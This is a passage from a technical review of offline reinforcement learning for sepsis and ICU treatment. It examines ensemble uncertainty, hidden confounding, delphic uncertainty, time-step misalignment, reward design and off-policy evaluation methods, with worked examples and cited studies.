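Most treatment studies use far fewer than 200 networks, so the uncertainty estimate itself varies by chance. If the networks' estimates are normally distributed, the standard deviation from five networks falls between 0.42 and 1.54 times its long-run value in 90% of training runs. With ten networks, the range is 0.61 to 1.37.

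Such variation can change which treatment a policy recommends. With a uniform prior, dose C has a value of 0.71 and an uncertainty of 0.25. Subtracting one standard deviation gives 0.46, which is below dose B's lower bound of 0.57. Suppose a five-network ensemble gets C's average exactly right, and only its standard deviation varies by chance. In about 15% of training runs, the standard deviation will be so small that C ranks first. So even an ensemble whose uncertainty is right on average can violate the second premise in a particular run.

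### Whether success on benchmarks carries over

On standard benchmarks, ensembles help. The ensemble method EDAC has the highest average in the D4RL scores that Upadhyay collected. On two large mazes, Ghasemipour and colleagues' method with 64 independent networks scored 72.6 and 71.4, compared with published scores of 39.6 and 47.5 for IQL and about 15 for CQL. The only reward in these mazes comes at the goal, much as the main reward in sepsis comes at the end of the stay, so a late reward alone is not enough to make ensembles fail.

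The maze data show a robot following arbitrary paths, so they include many different choices in similar places. ICU records contain much less variety, especially for the sickest patients. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that an ensemble could need an added CQL-style penalty when the data came from a narrow source, such as a single expert. They think the networks can't predict the value of poor actions if the data contain none. Larger ensembles also helped in the mazes but made no noticeable difference on the narrower walking data.

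The size of the penalty is another reason to doubt the uncertainty estimates. For the maze results, the researchers subtracted four or eight standard deviations. If the uncertainty were normally distributed and well calibrated, the true value would be more than four standard deviations below the estimate only about once in 30,000 cases. The need for such a large multiple suggests either that the spread among the networks' estimates understates the error or that extreme pessimism works well in these mazes. The researchers also chose the multiple by running policies, which a hospital can't do.

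Results from a medical simulator are less favourable. *EpiCare* (Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, 2024) simulated eight diseases, each with 16 possible treatments and an underlying condition that the policy could not observe directly. For each disease, it generated 131,072 courses of treatment in a simulated randomised trial. That is about six times the number of patients in Liu and colleagues' cohort, and randomisation covers the treatments much better than clinicians' choices do.

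With this much data, CQL did best, and IQL, TD3+BC and a plain deep Q-network also beat the simulated standard of care. EDAC, the ensemble method, scored below CQL, IQL and the plain network. Its lead on robot benchmarks didn't transfer to these diseases, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of uncertainty, because EDAC was designed for continuous actions and the researchers had to adapt it.

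The plain network succeeded without a conservative objective, so wide coverage and plentiful data seem to have prevented much of the harm that plain Q-learning can do. It earned more reward than IQL but caused more adverse events, which Hargrave and colleagues attribute to its tendency to overestimate future rewards. They conclude that offline reinforcement learning may improve on standard care given enough data, but apparently not with the small or moderate datasets typical of healthcare.

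*Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to get around this limit by joining parts of different patients' treatment into artificial courses. It reports better results with CQL on EpiCare with restricted data. The artificial courses may help a policy combine good treatments, but they add no observed outcomes. If an ensemble is trained on them, its uncertainty estimates could shrink as if the data came from more patients.

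The warning about shared targets applies to ICU data as much as to robotics, because it concerns how the algorithm works. The benchmark scores are much weaker evidence for intensive care, because they come from tasks with more varied data and from settings that researchers could tune by trial and error.

### What a convincing test would contain

A convincing test would use a simulator to generate many datasets that resemble ICU data. Each would have about 20,000 stays, a reward at the end of each stay, some treatments that clinicians rarely choose, and missing values and charting delays that depend on how ill the patient is. Researchers would train the whole system on each dataset and count how often its 90% intervals contain the true Q-value. The measured coverage for a given state and treatment would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points with 200 datasets and about 7 with 20.

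Studies should group treatments by how many patients received them and report interval coverage for each group. Otherwise, good coverage for common doses could hide the fact that nearly every interval for rare doses misses the true value. Studies should also report coverage for the treatments that the learned policy recommends, because choosing the treatment with the highest estimated value favours estimates that are too high by chance.

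The second part would use real records and hide some of the data to mimic rare treatments. Researchers would take several common treatments, keep only 5, 20 or 50 of the patients who received each, and compare the resulting intervals with the estimate from the remaining patients who received it. They would need to remove whole patients, not single steps. In some runs, they should remove patients selectively, for example by severity, because clinicians don't give rare treatments to a random sample.

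Next, the researchers would leave out groups that a hospital might encounter, such as emergency admissions, patients from another hospital or patients from the most recent years. For each group, they should report the change in prediction error next to the change in uncertainty. A large increase in error without an increase in uncertainty is the dangerous case.

They should also repeat the training with at least ten seeds and report how often the recommended treatment changes for the same patient. If the system returns uncertain decisions to clinicians, they should report how often the choice to return a decision changes too. They should set the penalty weight and any threshold for returning a decision before testing, since adjusting them afterwards could make almost any method look good.

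Finally, a simple baseline should go through the same tests. Luo and colleagues criticise research on treatment policies for leaving out naive baselines. A suitable one here is the penalty c/√n, where n is the number of patients. If an ensemble doesn't predict errors better than this penalty, its extra computation has no benefit.

Holding out patients can't reveal every error, because the data for the held-out patients and the rest come from the same set of charts. If clinicians chose a treatment for a reason the charts don't record, an interval computed from some patients can contain the estimate from all the others even though both are wrong.

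## Errors that uncertainty estimates do not register

Uncertainty penalties rest on the assumption that the remaining error in a value estimate comes from lack of data. This assumption fails for errors that would recur in every sample and every training run, and neither an ensemble nor a bootstrap can detect them.

### A hidden factor behind treatment and outcome

*Hidden confounding* occurs when a factor missing from the recorded state influences both treatment and outcome. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same recorded state, and clinicians gave each one either a low or a high dose of a vasopressor. At the bedside, 400 of the patients looked seriously ill, with cold and mottled skin, but nobody charted this. Clinicians gave the high dose to 90% of these patients and to 10% of the others.

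| Appearance | On low dose | Survived | On high dose | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill | 40 | 20 (50%) | 360 | 216 (60%) |
| Less ill | 540 | 513 (95%) | 60 | 57 (95%) |
| All, as charted | 580 | 533 (92%) | 420 | 273 (65%) |

The high dose helps the seriously ill and makes no difference to the rest. But an algorithm has only the last row. With survival scored as +1 and death as −1, that row gives the low dose a value of 0.84 and the high dose 0.30. The true values, with all 1,000 patients given the same dose, are 0.54 for the low dose and 0.62 for the high dose, so the estimates rank the doses in the wrong order.

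Every network in an ensemble trains on the merged records, so they all learn roughly the same wrong values. The 95% bootstrap interval for the low dose runs from 0.79 to 0.88. With 100 times as many patients treated in the same way, it would run from 0.83 to 0.84, still far from 0.54.

Conservative objectives don't help here, because both doses are common. BCQ and SPIBB would allow either dose and choose the low one. At α = 0.2, the CQL formula gives values of 0.82 and 0.32 for the two doses. A behaviour clone that picks the most common dose would also choose the low one.

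The clinicians' own care had a value of 0.61 because they matched the dose to the patient. Giving everyone the low dose would cause 36 more deaths per 1,000 patients. A policy that gave each dose as often as the clinicians did, but without matching it to the patient, would have a value of 0.57.

### A policy biased against treatment

Liu and colleagues ran into this problem with their sepsis policy. For each state, they used a test on 100 bootstrap samples to reject some actions, and marked the rest as *accepted*, or as *unobserved* if they never occurred in that state. A clinician would see a range of acceptable doses instead of a single recommendation. In one state, for example, the recommended action was 500–960 mL of fluid over 4 hours with no vasopressor. The range would usually be wider if an action's value varied a lot between bootstrap samples. The sorting handles lack of data sensibly,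 apart from the fault in the significance test described earlier.

Liu and colleagues judged 69.9% of clinicians' decisions suboptimal, and confounding could distort that figure even with a better test. In the example with 1,000 patients, the estimated values of the two doses differ by more than ten standard errors, so any standard test would reject the high dose even though it is better.

The learned values show signs of such a bias. A policy that always gave no vasopressors and the least fluid had about the same value as the clinicians' policy, with no significant difference. The learned policy's fluid doses were also closer to that minimal treatment than to the clinicians' doses. In septic shock, however, the learned policy chose the largest fluid volumes more often than clinicians did, though it chose the highest vasopressor doses less often.

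Liu and colleagues explain that sicker patients receive more treatment and die more often. If a state groups them with healthier patients, less treatment appears to improve survival, and the policy chooses less treatment for everyone in that state.

To fix this, they built states from the measurements that matter most for treatment and survival, whereas ordinary clustering gives every measurement similar weight. They used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds weighted sums of one set of variables that correlate as strongly as possible with another set. The first set held each patient's measurements and the treatments of the past 12 hours, and the second held the clinician's next action, whether the patient died, and whether the patient had sepsis or septic shock at that point. They then clustered the patients on the five most strongly correlated weighted sums.

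A check of the result covered the 15 states with the most septic shock. Without CCA, patients in shock had received a much higher median vasopressor dose than other patients in the same state. With CCA, the doses within each state were similar, which suggests that the new states contain more of the information that clinicians acted on.

But Liu and colleagues calculated the 69.9% figure after applying CCA, so either clinicians were wrong most of the time or a good deal of error remained. They don't report how the recommendations differed without CCA. CCA also only reweights recorded variables, so it couldn't separate patients by how their skin looked if nobody charted it.

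More detailed states also leave less data for each estimate. If the chart recorded who looked ill, the example would split into two states. Among the 400 seriously ill patients, the high dose would have the higher value, but only 40 patients received the low dose, and the difference would be just 1.2 standard errors. The split would replace a systematic error with a lack of data, which uncertainty estimates can register. A conservative objective would then correctly favour the high dose for these patients.

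Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the bootstrap can't detect biases in the dataset. They add that clinicians who know more about a patient than the algorithm does will probably get better outcomes than the algorithm estimates for their policy.

### Delphic uncertainty

In *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2024) try to measure how far hidden confounding could change a value. They define a *compatible world* as a set of assumptions about the hidden factor, the clinicians' choices and the outcomes that reproduces the recorded data exactly.

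The charted counts for the 1,000 patients are consistent with at least two explanations. In the first, there is no hidden factor, and the two doses have values of 0.84 and 0.30. In the second, clinicians reacted to how ill the patients looked, and the values are 0.54 and 0.62. Both explanations predict the same charts, so collecting more charts could not show which is true.

*Delphic uncertainty* is the variance of a Q-value across compatible worlds. Pace and colleagues add it to the usual split of the variance:

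Var(Q) = E[ Var(Q | θ, w) ] + E[ Var( E[Q | θ, w] | w ) ] + Var( E[Q | w] )

Here w is the world and θ is the set of parameters of the value model in that world. The three terms are the aleatoric, epistemic and delphic uncertainty. The delphic term can remain even with unlimited data and perfectly predictable outcomes. If the two worlds in the example are equally plausible, the square root of the delphic term is 0.15 for the low dose and 0.16 for the high dose.

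Nobody can list every compatible world, so Pace and colleagues train a small collection of models:

1. A network reads a patient's whole course and infers a distribution for a hidden factor z.
2. Two other networks use z and the recorded state to predict the clinician's action and the return. All three train together, with a penalty if the distribution of z moves far from a chosen prior.
3. The value of each action under the new policy is averaged over z.
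4. The researchers repeat this with different priors, network designs and numbers of hidden variables. The variance of the values across these models is the delphic uncertainty, u(s, a).

They then train CQL as usual but subtract λ · u(s, a) from each learning target, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Γ (gamma) measures the strength of confounding. It is the largest ratio between the probabilities of the same action under two values of the hidden factor. In the example, clinicians gave the high dose to 90% of one group and 10% of the other, so Γ is 9. With no confounding, Γ is 1.

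Pace and colleagues first tested the method on simulated sepsis patients. The simulated clinicians knew whether each patient had diabetes, but the dataset omitted this. Adding patients reduced epistemic uncertainty but not delphic uncertainty, which rose with Γ. Delphic uncertainty was highest for vasopressors, the only treatment whose effect was confounded by diabetes. In the simulator, their policy achieved higher returns than those trained with CQL, BCQ and behaviour cloning, especially under strong confounding.

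They also trained policies for fluids and vasopressors on more than 33,000 stays from the HiRID database, with a reward for avoiding circulatory failure. They hid some recorded variables during training, then used them to evaluate the policies. The table shows some of the estimated values, which have 95% intervals of roughly ±1.

| Variables hidden | Γ | Behaviour cloning | CQL | CQL with delphic penalty |
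|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 65.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Respiratory diagnosis | 4.4 | 64.0 | 65.9 | 64.7 |
| Age | 48.2 | 64.7 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| All 14 | about 200 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 62.2 |

CQL scored 2.8 points above behaviour cloning when no variables were hidden, but lost that lead when all 14 were hidden, so its gain from the rewards depended on having those variables in the data. The delphic penalty recovered about 3 points under strong confounding and gained nothing when no variables were hidden. Recording the variables improved scores more than the penalty did, since even behaviour cloning scored 65.4 when trained with all of them, compared with 62.2 for the penalised policy without them.

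"None" means only that the researchers hid nothing. They report that HiRID lacks medical history and socio-economic factors that influence treatment, so an evaluation based on HiRID can't adjust for these. The experiment therefore tests the method on confounders that the researchers chose and could measure.

The penalty also ignores the direction of the bias. In the example, the low dose has a higher average value across the two worlds (0.69 against 0.46) and slightly less delphic variance (0.022 against 0.026), so the penalised policy gives everyone the low dose whatever λ is. When confounding makes aggressive treatment look worse than it is, as Liu and colleagues describe, an extra penalty on that treatment could strengthen the bias. Delphic variance might be more useful for deciding when to return a decision to a clinician.

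The size of the estimate depends on which worlds the researchers include. If none of their models resembles the true hidden factor, the models can agree closely on a wrong value, just as an ensemble can. Pace and colleagues say it is still an open question how best to approximate the set of worlds. An alternative is *sensitivity analysis*, in which medical experts set a limit on Γ and researchers calculate the range of values that this limit allows. Pace and colleagues note that such ranges are often too wide to guide sequential decisions.

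The estimator may also have a fault. In step 3, the published formula multiplies each value by π(a|s) / b(a|s, z), the new policy's probability of the action divided by the clinicians' probability. The value of an action that the patient has already received shouldn't need this weight. For a policy that always gives the high dose, the formula produces 5.5 in the example's second world, although no return exceeds 1. If the code uses the same formula, part of the measured uncertainty reflects how rarely clinicians chose an action rather than how strongly a hidden factor influenced the outcome.

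### Treatments paired with later measurements

Another systematic error comes from the way researchers divide a stay into time steps. They usually summarise a patient's measurements over a window, such as 8:00 to 12:00, and pair the summary with the treatment given in the same window. If the clinician chose the treatment at 9:00, measurements taken after 9:00 are treated as if they had informed that choice.

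Suppose a patient's mean blood pressure is 55 mmHg from 8:00 until a nurse starts a vasopressor at 9:00, then 75 until noon. The average for the four-hour window is 70, so the dataset contains a patient with a pressure of 70 who received a vasopressor. A similar patient who went untreated and stayed at 55 is recorded with a pressure of 55 and no vasopressor.

Both patients were in the same condition when the decision was due, but their recorded states differ. The state in which the drug appears to have been chosen already includes the rise in pressure it caused, so the algorithm doesn't attribute the rise to the drug. In use, the policy would be given a pressure of 55 measured before treatment, and would base its advice on patients who had gone untreated or had not responded.

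Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo describe this error in *Off by a beat* (npj Digital Medicine, 2026). According to Emory University, where Tang works, 80% of the studies they examined contained it, including some of their own earlier work. Policies trained on the misaligned data recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states.

In simulations based on clinical data, such policies left mortality unchanged, while policies trained on correctly aligned data reduced it by 8–10%. It is unclear from the university's account whether this reduction is relative or in percentage points. If mortality started at 20%, a relative reduction would bring it to about 18%, and a percentage-point reduction would bring it to 10–12%. The figure also depends on how well the simulator represents patients. Because the error changes so many recommendations, the evidence that earlier policies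 need checking is stronger than the evidence for how many lives a corrected policy would save.

Neither an ensemble nor testing on held-out patients can reveal the error if all the data contain the same misalignment. Tang and colleagues warn that this inflates the performance figures.

A conservative objective also fails to detect this error, because it estimates clinicians' practice from the same misaligned data. In the example, it would keep the policy close to giving vasopressors at 70 mmHg and withholding them at 55, which is not what the clinicians decided. Behaviour cloning would copy the same mistake, so a high agreement rate on misaligned data does not show that a policy matches the clinicians' decisions.

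Pairing each summary with the treatment in the next window corrects this error. For example, the measurements from 4:00 to 8:00 go with the treatment from 8:00 to 12:00. Sun and Tang define their states and actions this way in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*.

The corrected data can still omit the change that prompted a treatment. If a patient's blood pressure was normal until 8:00 and fell at 8:30, and the clinician gave a vasopressor at 9:00, the corrected data pair a normal pressure with a vasopressor. The clinician reacted to a fall that the state doesn't include, which is a form of hidden confounding. Shorter time steps would reduce this problem.

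### The length of the time step

Sun and Tang trained BCQ policies with steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on the same 18,377 sepsis stays from MIMIC-III. They scored each policy on test data divided at each of the four step lengths. A score of 100 means that every patient survives, and clinicians score 94.1.

On 2-hour test data, the policy trained with 2-hour steps scored 95.2 (95% interval 92.6–97.1) and the one trained with 4-hour steps scored 91.4 (85.9–95.9), so the intervals overlap. On 4-hour test data, the policies trained with 1-, 2- and 4-hour steps all scored 94.9. Sun and Tang favour the shorter steps, but the pattern changed when they estimated the clinicians' choices within BCQ using a neural network instead of similar recorded patients, so the best step length is still uncertain.

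Clinicians don't make decisions at fixed intervals, so fixed time steps of any length misrepresent when decisions were made. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* found that forcing irregular decisions into fixed steps can produce policies that work well only when decisions follow those steps. The usual evaluation on old records can't detect this if the records were divided into the same steps.

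When every member of an ensemble uses 4-hour steps, the ensemble's uncertainty estimate does not include error caused by the step length. Training some members with 1-hour steps would reveal part of this error. A conservative objective can limit how often the policy departs from the recorded 4-hour totals, but it can't restore the order of events within those 4 hours.

### Rewards that leave something out

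Q-values can also be accurate for the wrong goal. A reward based only on survival is the same for a patient who recovers fully and one who leaves hospital with lasting organ damage. Close agreement between networks is not evidence that the reward captures what matters to patients.

Liu and colleagues tested a second reward, which added a score at each 4-hour step for any fall in the patient's risk of death, as predicted by a model they trained. With this reward, the share of clinicians' decisions that they judged suboptimal fell from 69.9% to 64.0%. The average recommended fluid dose also fell, from 485 to 419 mL per 4 hours, and the policy recommended vasopressors less often in sepsis and septic shock. Because the policy agreed with clinicians more often while recommending less treatment, the closer agreement is not evidence that its bias against treatment had shrunk.

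The added scores give some credit for a low predicted risk shortly before death. Without discounting, they sum to the predicted risk at the start minus the predicted risk at the last step before death or discharge. If two patients start with the same risk and both die, the one whose last predicted risk was 20% scores 0.7 higher than the one whose last predicted risk was 90%.

*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) derived a reward from discharge summaries instead. A language model rated each patient's course from 1, for death after a rapid and possibly preventable decline, to 5, for a good recovery. A second model learned a per-step reward that reproduced these rankings. The data covered 25,370 ICU stays from MIMIC-IV.

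Every policy was trained with the same CQL algorithm and settings to isolate the effect of the reward. The new reward produced policies associated with more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock, with mortality similar to that of policies trained on outcome-based rewards. A reward based only on mortality would not have reflected these differences. But discharge summaries have their own bias, because hospital staff write them after they know the outcome and may describe their own treatment favourably.

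Conservatism offers some protection against a poor reward. Clinicians try to avoid harms that the reward omits, such as fluid in the lungs, so a policy kept close to their choices also avoids some of those harms. The protection weakens as the penalty weight falls, and it doesn't extend to harms that clinicians commonly caused.

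## Testing the policies: evaluation on records and evidence from trials

Nearly every benefit claimed so far for a learned policy is an estimate from old records. Researchers make these estimates by off-policy evaluation, usually with weighted importance sampling, fitted Q-evaluation or doubly robust estimation. Each method estimates the results of treatment that many of the recorded patients never received. Randomised trials avoid this difficulty by giving patients the treatment and observing the results. In October 2026, a trial reported on when to start vasopressin in septic shock. An earlier study had applied reinforcement learning to the same question using records alone, so the two kinds of evidence can be compared, which is rarely possible.

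### Reweighting the recorded patients

Weighted importance sampling (WIS) keeps the recorded outcomes but changes how much each patient counts. Patients count for more if the new policy was likelier than their clinicians to choose the treatment they got. For a stay with T steps, the weight is

w = [ π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁) ] · [ π(a₂|s₂) / b(a₂|s₂) ] · … · [ π(a_T|s_T) / b(a_T|s_T) ]

where π is the new policy's probability of the recorded action and b is the clinicians'. The estimated value of the policy is the weighted average of the patients' returns G:

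V = Σ wᵢ · Gᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients reduces the variance, as Luo and colleagues explain. It also introduces a bias. For example, with a single patient, the weight cancels out, so the estimate is that patient's return whatever policy is being evaluated.

In the three-dose example, a policy that gives everyone dose B puts a weight of 1/0.23 on each of the 115 patients who received B and a weight of 0 on everyone else. The resulting estimate of 0.65 is correct. For a policy that gives everyone dose C, only the five patients who received C have any weight, and all five survived, so WIS gives the same inflated value of 1.00 as Q-learning.

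The *effective sample size* (ESS) shows how few patients an estimate depends on:

ESS = ( Σ w )² / Σ w²

If all weights are equal, the ESS is the number of patients. The ESS is 115 for the policy that always gives B and 5 for the one that always gives C. For a policy that gives half the patients B and half C, 120 patients have some weight, but the ESS is only 19, because each patient on C counts 23 times as much as a patient on B.

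WIS also requires the probability that clinicians would choose each treatment, which researchers have to estimate. Small errors in these estimates multiply over a stay. If a model puts the probability of the clinician's choice at 50% when the true probability is 60%, the ratio for that step is 1.2 times its correct value. After 12 such steps, the patient's weight is about nine times its correct value.

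### Why policies close to practice are easier to evaluate

Suppose a policy always recommends one action per state, and the records hold 4,000 stays of 12 steps each. A stay has a non-zero weight only if the clinician took the recommended action at every step. If the clinician's action matches the policy's with probability 0.6 at each step, independently of the other steps, about 9 stays (4,000 × 0.6¹²) match throughout. If the probability is 0.9, about 1,130 do.

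If 80% of patients survive, the 95% interval around the estimated survival rate is about ±26 percentage points with nine patients and about ±2 points with 1,130. So conservative objectives also make a policy's value much easier to estimate.

The same arithmetic applies to policies that choose among several actions at random. If the ESS for a single step is half the number of patients, then after 12 independent steps it is about 1/4,000 of that number. Letting a deterministic policy take other actions 1% of the time gives every stay some weight, but a single mismatch can reduce a stay's weight by a factor of a thousand, so the ESS hardly changes.

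In real records, a policy's agreement with clinicians is correlated from step to step. A stable patient may receive no vasopressor for days, and a policy that recommends none will match the whole stay. Full matches are therefore probably more common among patients who need little treatment and mostly survive. Weighting can compensate for this only if the model of clinicians' choices is accurate and enough severely ill patients also match.

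Differences in length of stay can also reduce the effective sample size (ESS). Suppose half of the 4,000 stays last 4 steps and half last 12, and clinicians have a 60% probability of taking the policy's action at each step. About 259 short stays and 4 long ones will match the policy at every step. Each matching long stay gets about 60 times the weight of a matching short one, because it has to represent many more stays that didn't match. The ESS is therefore 17, although more than 260 stays have a non-zero weight.

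Researchers often cap large weights to reduce the variance, but this can bias the result. In this example, a cap of 50 reduces the long stays' share of the estimate from a half to a tenth. If 95% of patients with short stays and 70% of those with long stays survive, overall survival is 82.5%, but the capped estimate is 92.5%. The policy would appear to raise survival by ten percentage points even if it had no effect.

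The AI Clinician's reported value of 84.5 came from weighted importance sampling (WIS) on 79,073 admissions. If clinicians had a 50% chance of agreeing with the policy at each step, only about 5 of 79,073 14-step stays would match it throughout. A large database can therefore yield a small effective sample.

A policy can be easy to evaluate without helping patients. One that exactly copies recorded practice gives every patient a weight of 1, so it has the highest possible ESS but doesn't improve care. In the three-dose example, dose B is better than dose A, but giving everyone B has an ESS of 115, compared with 380 for A. A hospital that chose policies by their ESS would tend to choose ones that imitate existing practice. A low ESS means that the records can't show whether a policy is good, which is a reason to distrust the estimate but not evidence that the policy is harmful.

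### Fitting a model of the policy's value

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) doesn't need matching stays. It trains a Q-function for the finished policy by repeating one regression:

Qₖ₊₁ = the function Q that minimises Σ ( Q(s, a) − [ r + γ · Σ π(a′|s′) · Qₖ(s′, a′) ] )²

The outer sum is over the recorded steps, and the inner sum is over the possible next actions. The policy's estimated value is the average of Σ π(a|s₀) · Q(s₀, a) over the patients' first states s₀. FQE uses the same target as Q-learning, except that it averages over the policy's own next actions instead of taking the maximum.

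FQE therefore doesn't add new optimism by taking a maximum. But Q-learning has already chosen dose C because it had the highest estimated value, and FQE trained on the same records values C at 1.00 again. If the policy recommends a treatment that nobody gave, FQE extrapolates, so it can produce a plausible number for any policy, however far from the records. With WIS, a low ESS is at least a warning, if researchers report it. DeepVent, for example, had a high FQE score that tests on simulated patients contradicted.

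FQE belongs to a family called direct methods, which Luo and colleagues describe with a formula that uses action values under recorded practice. Taken literally, that formula gives the value of following the policy for one treatment and usual care afterwards, whereas FQE estimates the value of following the policy for the rest of the stay. Two studies that both report a "direct method" may therefore be estimating different things.

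### Combining the two

Doubly robust estimation starts from a fitted value and corrects it with the recorded outcomes. Working backwards from the last step of each stay, it computes

V_DR(t) = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t · [ r_t + γ · V_DR(t+1) − Q̂(s_t, a_t) ]

Here Q̂ is the fitted Q-function, V̂(s) is its average over the policy's actions, and ρ is the ratio π(a|s) / b(a|s) for that step. The term in square brackets is the difference between what happened and what the model predicted.

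Suppose a policy gives everyone dose B, and the model wrongly values B at 0.80. Patients on B had a mean return of 0.65, so the correction averages −0.15 and the final estimate is 0.65. If the model is instead right about B, but the researchers overestimate by a factor of two how often clinicians chose it, the gaps between patients' returns and the model's value average zero. The wrong ratio then has no effect, and the estimate is again 0.65. The method is called doubly robust because it needs only one of the two models to be right, either the one for returns or the one for clinicians' choices. If both are wrong in these ways, the estimate is 0.725.

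In practice, both can be wrong at once. For dose C, the fitted value and the correction come from the same five survivors, so the estimate is 1.00. Over many steps, the ratios multiply as they do in WIS, so a few patients can dominate the correction. In the earlier example of hidden confounding, all three evaluation methods would favour the wrong dose.

Agreement between the methods is thus weaker evidence than it seems, since they share the same records and often the same fitted model.

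### When the evaluators disagree

Researchers recognised these problems early. In 2018, the year the AI Clinician appeared, Gottesman and colleagues published a paper on off-policy evaluation, with sepsis treatment as its running example. Luo and colleagues cite that paper and a 2019 article by Jeter and colleagues as early criticism of the field. By 2024, there was still no standard evaluation method. The AI Clinician's developers had used WIS, Raghu's group variants of doubly robust estimation, and the DeepVent study a direct method.

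Luo and colleagues ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on MIMIC-III sepsis data. The ranking of algorithms changed with the evaluation method and the definition of the reward. In some settings, policies that chose treatments at random scored better than the learned ones.

Random dosing is unlikely to be good for patients, but WIS can favour it. A uniformly random policy gives each of the 25 actions a probability of 4%, so the ratio of its probability to the clinicians' is 0.1 for an action they chose 40% of the time and 2 for one they chose 2% of the time. WIS multiplies these ratios across steps. Over 12 steps, a patient who always got such rare actions would have a weight of 4,096, while one who always got the common actions would have almost none. The score then depends on whether a few patients who received unusual treatment survived.

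A random policy is a good check on the evaluation method. Luo's (2025) Oxford doctoral thesis, *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, applies this idea to insulin dosing and uses naive baselines to help choose the evaluation method. Luo also recommends evaluating policies separately by patient group to find the patients who might benefit most. This makes clinical sense, but each group has fewer matching stays than the whole dataset.

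Different estimators can rate even very simple policies differently. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) evaluated policies on MIMIC-III sepsis data with two estimators, one of which, LURE, accounts for treatments not shown in the records. The outcome was a total based on the SOFA organ-failure score, so lower is better.

| Policy | Standard estimator (95% interval) | LURE (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
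| Always give IV fluid | 66.3 (63.8–68.8) | 62.1 (60.2–64.0) |
| Never give IV fluid | 67.2 (62.4–71.9) | 68.6 (67.0–70.2) |

The standard estimator finds almost no difference between the policies, but LURE's estimates clearly favour giving fluid to everyone. An interval from one estimator therefore leaves out the uncertainty about which estimator to use. Nobody knows the true values, so the comparison can't show which estimator is right, and LURE's narrower intervals may reflect a better method or simply stronger assumptions.

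Some researchers evaluate policies in a simulator built from patient records. *EHR-MPC* (2026) plans sepsis treatment with such a simulator, called a learned digital twin, and reports both WIS and simulated results. The paper notes that WIS has high variance when the new policy differs a lot from the observed one, and that simulated results depend on how accurate the model is. It also warns that a planner could score well by exploiting the model it plans with. A separately built simulator would be a stronger test, unless it learned from the same misleading records.

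### A policy designed for evaluation

In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) design their policy to be easy to evaluate. They train a language model to imitate clinicians' choices among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. At each step, the system draws several candidate treatments from this model, and a separate Q-network ranks them. The ranking also favours candidates on which the network's two value estimates agree. A second language model explains the choice only after it is made, so a persuasive explanation can't influence the treatment.

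The system computes the exact probability of each action, so researchers can evaluate it by any of the methods above. The number of candidates limits how far the system can depart from imitation. With N candidates, the system is at most N times as likely to choose an action as the imitation model is to propose it.

In the three-dose example, suppose the imitation model reproduces clinicians' choices exactly, the system draws four candidates, and the Q-network ranks doses by their mean return. The policy would give C to 4% of patients, B to 63% and A to 33%. This limits the damage from the lucky dose, because C is rarely among the candidates. But the ESS in this state is about half the number of patients, so with 4,000 patients it would fall to about 1 over 12 independent steps like this one.

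Pei and colleagues used doubly robust estimation on held-out MIMIC-III patients and estimated that the system's value exceeded the clinicians' by 0.214 (95% interval 0.091–0.300). FQE also gave the system a higher value. The system needed fewer capped ratios than a policy that simply maximised the Q-network's estimates, so the imitation step seems to make evaluation easier. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that drawing candidates from an imitation model doesn't guarantee that the records cover every selected action. The language model can assign some probability to a treatment that no similar patient received.

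### A learned rule for starting vasopressin

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked when clinicians should add vasopressin for patients with septic shock who are already receiving norepinephrine. Their study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), covered 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. They trained a rule for starting vasopressin on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it on another 628 from the same hospitals and on 10,217 from MIMIC-IV, eICU and a group of hospitals in Pennsylvania.

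The study divided each stay into one-hour steps, for up to 120 hours after the onset of shock. At each step the rule either starts vasopressin or doesn't. The reward combined death in hospital with changes in lactate, blood pressure, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose. The article mentions no conservative objective or uncertainty penalty, but it leaves the details of the algorithm to a supplement. It reports uncertainty only in the evaluation, as confidence intervals.

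The rule differs greatly from clinical practice. Under the rule, 87% of patients in the external data would have received vasopressin, compared with the 31% who did. Treatment would have started at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 µg/kg/min instead of 0.37, and after 4 hours of shock instead of 5. In the 2,362 cases where the rule recommended vasopressin and clinicians gave it at some point, they started it in the recommended hour in only 338 (14%).

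These figures limit how much information weighted importance sampling can draw from the records. The rule never called for vasopressin in 1,333 external patients, and another 338 received it in the recommended hour, so at most about 1,670 stays, or one in six, match the rule throughout. If the evaluation treats the rule as deterministic over the whole stay, the effective sample size can't exceed this number, and unequal weights would lower it.

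Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated that the rule's reward was 31 points higher than the clinicians' across the validation data (95% interval 15 to 52). In the 628 patients from the hospitals whose data they had used to train it, the difference was 15 points (interval −48 to 129). The points combine several measures, so they don't translate directly into lives saved.

The better-known result comes from a separate analysis of mortality. The researchers checked whether each patient's treatment agreed with the rule in each hour, and weighted the patients to adjust for recorded differences in their condition. Agreement was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73–0.91) and much lower odds of needing kidney replacement therapy (0.47), but not with lower odds of needing mechanical ventilation (1.00).

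In the same kind of analysis, three simpler rules, including one that started vasopressin when norepinephrine exceeded 0.7 µg/kg/min, did worse than clinicians' usual care. This counts in favour of OVISS because it shows that agreement with an arbitrary rule doesn't automatically look beneficial. But all three rules delay treatment until patients are very ill, so they are easy to outperform.

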